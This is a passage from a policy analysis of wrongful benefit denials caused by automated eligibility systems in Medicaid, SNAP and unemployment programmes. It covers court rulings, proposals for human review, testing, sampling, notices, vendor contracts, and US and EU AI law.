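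The idea may understate the role of rules. An overloaded phone line causes delay, but the automatic denial on day 30 turned that delay into lost benefits. A state that logged failed calls could leave those applications open. Deciding when a queue becomes unlawful is harder. Some waiting is unavoidable when legislatures limit staff, no federal standard sets a maximum wait, and Los Angeles had a procedural denial rate of about 30 percent in 2018–19 without a ruling that its queues were unlawful. Targets for average wait times can also backfire, because agencies can meet them by disconnecting more callers. A cap on denials for missed interviews makes that tactic less useful.

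### Why appeals miss systematic errors

The appeal figures that agencies cite can make a bad process look good. In the invented state, suppose 2 percent of the 5,250 eligible people who lost coverage appeal, and all 105 win. Another 25 ineligible people appeal and lose. The agency could report that it had to reverse only 1 percent of its terminations, while critics could report that people won 81 percent of appeals. Neither figure shows that 51 percent of the terminations were wrong, or that 98 percent of the people wrongly cut off would still be without coverage.

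The Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Mathews*, where the reversal rate for disability decisions was 58.6 percent among reconsidered cases that people appealed but 3.3 percent overall. Florida's lawyers also used a large base when they described the mistakes shown at trial as four cases out of four million. Howard rejected this argument because the evidence about how the state made decisions had convinced her that there was a significant risk of error throughout.

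Few people appeal even when their chances are decent. The federal health department's inspector general found that people in Medicaid managed care plans appealed about 11 percent of refusals to authorize treatment in 2019, and that the plans reversed more than a third of the appealed refusals. People may know even less about what went wrong when the decision concerns eligibility rather than treatment. Success rates are a poor guide to unappealed cases because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. However, Michigan reversed most of its fraud findings when it later reviewed them.

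An appeal also corrects only one case at a time. A.V. lost coverage twice for the same reason, and Lily Mezquita's family lost theirs by mistake at least four times in about a year, even after the state knew she was part of the suit. A hearing officer can restore a family's coverage but usually can't change the software, and the agency has little reason to look for others with the same problem. Australia's welfare department kept averaging incomes for more than two years after a tribunal first rejected the practice. Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar whom Daw and colleagues cite, argued from Social Security disability cases that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. He thought fairness depended more on how an agency manages and checks its decisions.

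Stewart distinguishes being told why a decision was made from being able to show that it was wrong. In 126 of his 168 cases, the main obstacle was that people could not get the evidence. The sample leaves out everyone who never sued, so it can't show which obstacle is most common. He proposes letting people change the inputs and see whether the outcome changes, without seeing the code. Using such a test, A.V.'s mother could have rerun the calculation with everyone in her family counted. It would have helped Kimber Taylor only if she knew that her income should not have mattered.

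Individual appeals are still worth protecting because a hearing request can keep a family insured within days, while the Florida suit took more than three years from filing to the appeals court's ruling and the Missouri suit is older. Comparing appeals can also help an agency find a fault, for instance by counting how many reversals involve the same household error.

### Limits on suing a state

Class actions can address errors that individual appeals miss, but they have become harder to base on the Medicaid Act. People usually sue state officials under a civil rights statute that covers rights secured by the Constitution and federal laws. In June 2025, in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic*, the Supreme Court held that patients could not use this statute to enforce the Medicaid Act provision that lets them choose any qualified provider. The majority reasoned that laws attaching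 conditions to federal money rarely give individuals rights they can enforce in court, and that the usual remedy for a violation is for the federal government to withhold the money.

*Medina* did not concern the parts of the Medicaid Act that require fair hearings and prompt decisions, but states can now argue that the same reasoning applies to them. A month later, Howard allowed the Florida plaintiffs to drop their claim under the Medicaid Act. Her ruling does not explain why, but the timing suggests that *Medina* was the reason. The plaintiffs won on constitutional grounds alone, which *Medina* did not affect. The Tennessee and Missouri rulings came before *Medina* and relied partly on federal statutes, so they may be more vulnerable to challenge.

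The constitutional route has limits too. The right to a fair procedure cannot help someone whom a lawful rule excludes. The Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants have the same protection as current recipients, although most lower courts that have considered the question think they do. Since *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), federal courts generally cannot order a state to pay benefits it wrongly withheld in the past. That is probably why the Florida order includes instructions for asking the state to pay old bills but does not require the state to pay them.

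If enforcement is left to the federal government, the outlook for wrongly denied people is uncertain. CMS can act quickly and on a large scale, as it did in 2023 when it made states restore coverage to nearly half a million people after the household software fault. But withholding Medicaid money from a state could hurt the people it is meant to protect, and the penalties that Congress tightened in 2025 apply to payments for ineligible people, not to wrongful denials.

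## What oversight the evidence calls for

Hearings and lawsuits correct wrongful denials only after they happen, and most people who wrongly lose a benefit never ask for a hearing. The failures described so far suggest seven measures an agency can take earlier, or for everyone at once. All cost money, and as of December 2026 the law requires only some of them.

### Automate approvals and send every adverse result to a person

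Michigan's unemployment software issued fraud findings on its own, and 93 percent of those that no person had reviewed were wrong. Similar record matching renews people's Medicaid without any paperwork. Records are better at confirming eligibility than at ruling it out. In the invented state, nearly everyone whom the records confirmed was eligible, but so were most of the people whom they did not confirm. Software can therefore approve cases alone, but an employee should make any decision to refuse, reduce or end a benefit.

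If staff time costs $50 an hour, spending half an hour reviewing each of the hypothetical state's 10,250 planned terminations would cost about $256,000, or $25 a case. An agency could meet the requirement on paper by assigning the reviews to staff who lack the time or authority to overrule the computer and simply click through its decisions.

Under the June 2026 Medicaid rule, CMS lets a state treat an applicant's own statement that she does not meet the work requirement as verified, which makes a conversation with a person especially useful. In Arkansas, all 22 people surveyed who said they had not reported because they did not meet the requirement did meet it. A worker who asked such an applicant what she earned last month would catch the mistake.

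Federal staffing rules stop just short of requiring a human decision. CMS reminds states that only government agencies with merit-based staffing may determine Medicaid eligibility. This determines which organization is responsible, but it doesn't require an employee to look at the case, and in most states the computer closes a case when no renewal form arrives. SNAP law is stricter because it requires public employees to interview households and decide eligibility, but this requirement may be loosening. USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) invites states to propose demonstration projects that test other staff in this role while the department reviews the rule.

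Medicaid requires a qualified person's approval to deny treatment, but a computer may end someone's coverage without it. Before a Medicaid health plan refuses or reduces care, someone with suitable expertise must approve the decision. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, recommends that CMS confirm that this rule also covers denials proposed by software.

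Voluntary industry guidance would close this gap, but only for those who follow it. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026) expects states to use AI for tasks such as processing documents and finding exemptions. In its guides, CHAI calls for a ban on fully automated denials and for safeguards against software that denies by default when data are missing or conflicting.

### Test on real past cases, then run without removals

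In 2023, 30 states discovered that their renewal software checked eligibility for whole households instead of for each person. By then, nearly half a million people had lost coverage. Testing the software on past cases would have exposed this fault if the cases had included a household where the mother earned too much to qualify but her children were eligible.

A fault that affects one renewal in 1,000 would hit 100 people in the hypothetical state, but a random sample of 500 past cases would miss it about 61 percent of the time. Testers should therefore add unusual cases, such as mixed households, seasonal workers and people with one month of heavy overtime, and have experienced staff determine the right answer for each beforehand. Someone must also be required to act on the results. Australia's own 2014 test showed that income averaging was unreliable, but the department went ahead with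 it anyway.

The next step is a trial run, in which the new check runs on live cases but nobody is removed. Suppose a work check flags 7,000 of 100,000 people, and 2,000 of those flagged fail the requirement. Covering those 2,000 for six more months at $10,000 a year costs $10 million. Covering the other 5,000 costs $25 million, but the law already entitles them to that coverage.

A trial run delays a rule that elected legislators passed. Its results may also mislead, because people have less reason to answer a letter if they won't lose coverage for ignoring it. Phoning a sample of the people flagged would correct for that.

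CMS has made such a trial optional through June 2027. It can also exempt a state from the work requirement until the end of 2028 at the latest, but it expects the first exemption to last no more than six months and to go only to states with extraordinary, severe or unexpected problems. In *Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements*, McIntyre, Giraldo and colleagues at Harvard (2026) warn that the necessary system changes may take longer than the first year. They explain that claims for medical visits can take three months or more to reach the state's system, and that connecting clinical records from hospitals and doctors may take several years.

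SNAP has firmer rules for launching a new system. The Food and Nutrition Administration, the part of USDA that oversees SNAP, sets requirements for moving a new eligibility system from testing to a pilot and from the pilot to full use. A pilot decides real cases, so it can cut off households' benefits. According to PolicyRisk (2026), a website that summarizes federal notices, USDA also proposed in January that states report quarterly data from just before a major change until a year after it is fully in place.

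### Measure wrongful denials by sampling closed cases

Federal auditors sample Medicaid payments, so they miss people whose coverage a state wrongly ended. An agency could find them by drawing a random sample of closed cases and checking whether each person qualified on the day coverage ended. Reviewers would use later wage reports and medical claims, and phone the person.

In the invented state, where 51 percent of terminations were wrong, a sample of 400 terminations would normally estimate that rate to within about five percentage points. Reviewing the sample would cost $60,000, at three hours a case and $50 an hour. Comparing five groups, such as people with disabilities or speakers of different languages, would take about 400 cases from each group and cost $300,000 in total.

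Reviewers will not be able to find some people. If they settled 240 of the 400 cases and found 51 percent of those wrong, the share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 31 to 71 percent, depending on how many of the other 160 were wrong. The agency should publish that range, since the people it cannot reach may be those who did not get its letters.

Results broken down by group matter because a person who knows only about their own denial cannot see a pattern. Stewart cites a US hiring case, settled for $365,000, in which regulators showed that software rejected older applicants. They could show this only because they had the outcomes for many applicants.

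States have understandable reasons to resist publishing their wrongful denial rates. A state that does so will look worse than a neighbor that never measures its rate, and will give evidence to anyone who sues it. Requiring the same sample from every state, as the federal government already does for payment errors, would fix the unfair comparison but not the legal risk.

Existing reports are a start, but they count outcomes without establishing who was eligible. Before the pandemic, only 13 states had renewal data good enough to analyze, according to McIntyre and colleagues. Now all states report every month. The June rule adds reports on the work requirement, and CMS can order a state to do more outreach if its results shift sharply or it has more procedural removals than other states. Medicaid's quality control rules also require states to review a small sample of denials and terminations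 between federal payment audits, but those reviews don't produce a national error rate.

In the meantime, a rise in new applications can serve as a cheaper warning sign. McIntyre and colleagues note that after the pandemic, new applications rose more in states with many procedural removals, which suggests that some of the people removed were still eligible and came back.

### Give specific reasons and the data used

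Florida's notices left out the household size, income and income limit behind each decision, so A.V.'s parents could not see that the state had miscounted their family. An adequate notice to David would list the $1,950 monthly income, the employer whose wage report it came from, the quarter it covered and the $1,800 limit.

More detail can make a letter harder to read and could show a dishonest claimant which records the state checks. A letter sent to an old address could also reveal someone's earnings to a stranger. A good compromise would be to put the figures and their source on the first page and give the person the rest of the file on request. Withholding the wage figure would do little to stop fraud, because claimants already know what their employers paid them.

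Medicaid law requires notices to give specific reasons, and the Florida ruling also requires that state to print the figures. But under the June rule, CMS does not require a notice of noncompliance with the work requirement to list the records the state searched. If the software missed a woman's medical claims because it didn't have her hospital's data, she would learn that it found no exemption but not that the data was missing.

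Agencies also have to keep the evidence behind a decision until the hearing. If a vendor updates its model in October, a hearing officer in January may be unable to reproduce a September decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system covering its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. Similarly, states seeking USDA approval to use AI in SNAP must explain how they will audit individual actions taken by the technology to support an appeal. This requirement doesn't cover bots that follow fixed rules, though they can also make mistakes.

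### Keep benefits running until the review ends

Michigan seized wages and tax refunds from people whose fraud findings it later reversed, and Eli McCreary in Nebraska canceled a CT scan after losing his Medicaid. Continuing benefits until someone has checked the case prevents harm that a later refund cannot undo.

Medicaid already provides much of this protection. CMS bars states from ending coverage while a person still has time to answer a notice of noncompliance, and a prompt appeal keeps coverage in place longer. SNAP's protection lapses at renewal, when a missed interview is most likely to end benefits.

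If a careful review delayed each of the invented state's terminations by one month, covering the 5,000 ineligible people for that month would cost about $4.2 million, at $833 each. Some would also appeal just to gain time. The threat of having to repay the cost of care discourages such appeals, but a fairer rule would forbid the agency from recovering that cost if the notice was inadequate, or for any month in which the agency had missed its own deadline to decide.

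Continuing benefits during an appeal does not help new applicants, who have no benefits to continue. Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Brighton, Michigan, qualified for Medicaid but was refused it in 2025 because of an error in the state's benefits system. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) report in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* that the state reversed the decision only after months of pushback, and that she wanted to give up several times. Temporary coverage during an applicant's appeal would have helped her, but it would also cover people who turn out to be ineligible, and the state knows less about applicants than about people it has already approved.

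### Halt terminations at a set threshold and reinstate everyone affected

After a tribunal rejected income averaging in 2017, Australia's welfare department corrected individual cases but kept using the method on everyone else. In 2023, by contrast, CMS told states to stop removals caused by the household fault and restore everyone affected. That halt depended on CMS choosing to intervene, whereas a threshold set in advance would make a halt automatic.

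If a state had to stop terminations whenever more than 5 percent of a sample proved wrong, the invented state, with 51 percent, could never remove anyone. A workable limit might start near the current error rate and fall each year. The state should also track narrower measures, such as how often the software rejects each type of document, because a small fault may not show up in the overall rate. An independent auditor should set the limit, because a ministry counting on the savings has a reason to choose a lax one.

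A false alarm would have a modest cost. If the hypothetical state's terminations were spread evenly over the year, a one-month halt would keep about 417 ineligible people covered, for roughly $350,000. Officials could object that the law requires them to remove ineligible people whatever the error rate, so legislatures would have to authorize the halt. Mass reinstatement also restores coverage to some ineligible people, but the state can check them again with corrected software.

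Nothing in federal law now automatically halts a state programme. CMS can limit a state's federal payments, but only after giving the state notice and a chance for a hearing.

### Make vendors answerable

Vendors wrote or ran several of the systems that failed. Tennessee's Deloitte-built software loaded the wrong data, Idaho withheld its formula as a trade secret, and some of IBM's call center workers in Indiana recommended denials prematurely to make processing times look better. A contract that rewards speed can therefore produce wrongful denials even if the software works.

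A better contract would require wrong denials to be measured as closely as wrong approvals. It would let the state and its auditors run test cases through the system and rerun disputed decisions on old versions, which the vendor would have to keep. The vendor would also have to fix its own faults at no extra charge and tell all its client states about any fault found in one state's system. Because so many states use Deloitte, a warning from Tennessee or Michigan could protect people elsewhere.

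Bidders will charge more for accepting these risks, and they can fairly refuse to pay for mistakes in a state's instructions or for late changes in federal rules. Contracts should therefore separate faults in the code from faults in the policy the state supplied. States have little bargaining power shortly before a deadline, and most are keeping their existing vendors. For these reasons, Mello and Nagireddy, in the article that Stanford Health Policy summarizes, want federal policy to encourage competition.

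Federal rules already generally require states to own software that contractors write with federal money, and to give the federal health department access to the system and its contractors' records. Commercial products sold at market prices fall outside the ownership rule, which probably exempts most AI models. To prevent conflicts of interest, CMS's June rule bars states from letting a health plan, or a contractor with financial ties to one, decide whether an enrollee meets the work requirement. Plans may still remind enrollees about the requirement and share medical data that could prove an exemption. No federal rule requires a vendor to publish faults in its system or warn other states about them.

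### How far AI law reaches

The main federal policy on AI in government is a 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It presumes AI to be "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for deciding whether someone keeps a benefit, for detecting benefit fraud, or for imposing a penalty. An agency must test such a system before launch and have someone outside the development team review a written impact assessment. After launch, it must monitor the results, offer affected people a timely human review, and stop using the AI if it falls short. These duties can apply even if a person makes the final decision.

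The memo would cover AI that the Social Security Administration used to decide who keeps disability benefits. It does not cover state-run Medicaid, SNAP or unemployment insurance, because OMB governs only federal agencies' own use of AI. It also excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so even in a federal agency it would not have covered income averaging or an automatic denial on day 30. Officials can waive its requirements for a particular system, limited pilots are exempt, and it gives the public no enforceable rights. A companion memo on purchasing covers AI bought by or on behalf of federal agencies, according to the National Law Review.

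State AI laws vary widely. A 2023 Connecticut law requires the state to inventory and assess the AI its agencies use, and a Texas law requires agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Neither law guarantees that a person will decide a benefit case.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, classing as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Like the American memo, the act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. It would cover a self-learning risk model like the Dutch tax office's, but not the all-or-nothing repayment rule that ruined families.

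The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing, even by simple software, and that have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's highest court held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the organization receiving it relies on it heavily. An agency therefore cannot avoid the restriction by having an employee approve every score. But national law can authorize automated decisions if it includes safeguards.

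The table shows where each requirement stands in the United States. "Binding" includes conditions that federal agencies must meet under the OMB memo.

| Requirement | Medicaid | SNAP | Federal agencies' own high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes adverse decisions | Absent; industry guides advise it | Binding for eligibility decisions, though a bot may send some adverse notices | Human oversight binding, but loosely defined |
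| Tests and a trial run | Tests advisory; trial run optional to June 2027 | Tests and a pilot binding for new systems; trial run absent | Tests binding; trial run absent |
| Samples of closed cases, published by group | Small samples binding; published results by group absent | Samples binding, but they mainly test procedure; results by group absent | Monitoring binding; samples absent |
| Reasons and data used | Reasons binding; data binding where a court orders it | Reasons binding; data absent | Human review binding; data absent |
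| Benefits continue during review | Binding if the person appeals in time | Binding until the approved period ends | Absent |
| Automatic halt and mass reinstatement | Absent, though CMS can intervene | Absent | Duty to stop failing AI binding; reinstatement absent |
| Vendor duties | Government access and conflict rules binding; disclosure of faults absent | Government access binding; disclosure of faults absent | Contract terms mostly advisory |

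The protections that bind states most firmly, notice and continued benefits, come from older law on fair procedure and apply whatever technology a state uses. Newer AI policies mostly regulate models, not the fixed rules and deadlines that caused most of the documented harm.

### Fraud, cost and delay

Opponents of these requirements can argue that every extra step keeps some ineligible people enrolled while federal officials are demanding stricter control. Bloomberg Government's *HHS to Use AI to Check States’ Medicaid Audits* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the federal health department told all 50 governors it would use AI to find states that repeatedly fail to resolve fraud-audit findings, and that it might withhold Medicaid payments. A state official who adopts all seven requirements would risk penalties for wrongful approvals without any federal reward for preventing wrongful denials.

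Under these requirements, an agency could still match records, select suspicious cases for investigation and recover overpayments it could prove. Sampling closed cases would help fraud investigations by showing which checks mostly find ineligible people and which mostly catch eligible people who missed a letter.

In the invented state, oversight costs would include $256,000 for human review, $300,000 for samples covering five groups, perhaps $500,000 for clearer notices, and $4.2 million for an extra month of coverage for ineligible people. Together these come to about $5.2 million in the first year, or half a percent of the $1 billion it costs to cover 100,000 people. If the reviews preserved coverage for half of the 5,250 eligible people who would otherwise lose it, the cost would be about $2,000 a person. Covering those 2,625 people would cost more, up to $26 million a year. The legislature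 promised them that coverage, but it will appear as a new cost if the state budgeted on the assumption that they would drop out.

A better objection is that oversight causes delay. Caputo describes how procedures meant to make agencies accountable have accumulated until they slow government down and make it harder to understand. A recent revision of one air pollution standard took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments, all to change a single number. If every software update needed a similar procedure, states would put off repairs, including those that would restore people's benefits.

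He would require new process only when a change to a model amounts to changing the rule it applies, and he would let one audit support many decisions. Benefits agencies could also make a correction the same day if it can only restore or extend benefits, and test it first if it might remove people. Some corrections do both, and those should be tested first too.

### Simplifying the rules instead

Supervising software may be the wrong priority if the rules require information that no record contains. *A Guide to Reducing Coverage Losses*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, recommends that states choose the least demanding options the Medicaid work requirement allows. These include checking only one month of activity, and only at renewal, adopting every optional exemption, and accepting people's own statements where possible.

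How many months of work a state requires can matter more than the quality of its software. Suppose a worker reaches 80 hours in nine months out of ten, and the months she falls short are random. If the state checks one month, she passes 90 percent of the time. She passes 73 percent of the time if it requires three consecutive months, and 53 percent if it requires all six months between renewals. If any one of the six is enough, she almost never fails. Even software that applied every rule correctly could leave her insured under one rule and uninsured under another.

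Simpler rules also require less proof, and Nebraska's early renewals suggest that income is by far the easiest route to prove. For income missing from the wage file, CBPP suggests letting people connect their payroll provider, gig platform or bank account, which then sends the agency a report. This would help a driver who works through an app but not someone paid in cash, and some people will not want to let the state see their bank account.

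A simple rule can also be harsh. The Dutch rule that took away a parent's benefit for a whole year over one small fault was easy to apply, as were Michigan's ban on food aid for anyone with a felony warrant and Australia's income averaging. Simplification protects people only if the simpler test favours approval when the facts are incomplete, which means covering more people whom a stricter test would exclude. Someone who believes Medicaid should go only to adults who work regularly has a reason to prefer the three-month check, despite its paperwork.

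States can simplify only so far. They cannot waive the work requirement, and from 2028 they must ask for documents in many cases where they can now accept a statement. SNAP renewals cannot be fully automated because they require an interview, as McIntyre and colleagues point out. Exemptions for illness are the hardest to simplify, because a plain list of diagnoses exempts many people who can work, and any stricter test requires judgment. A state that chose every lenient option would have far fewer cases to review, but those cases would include many of its sickest applicants.
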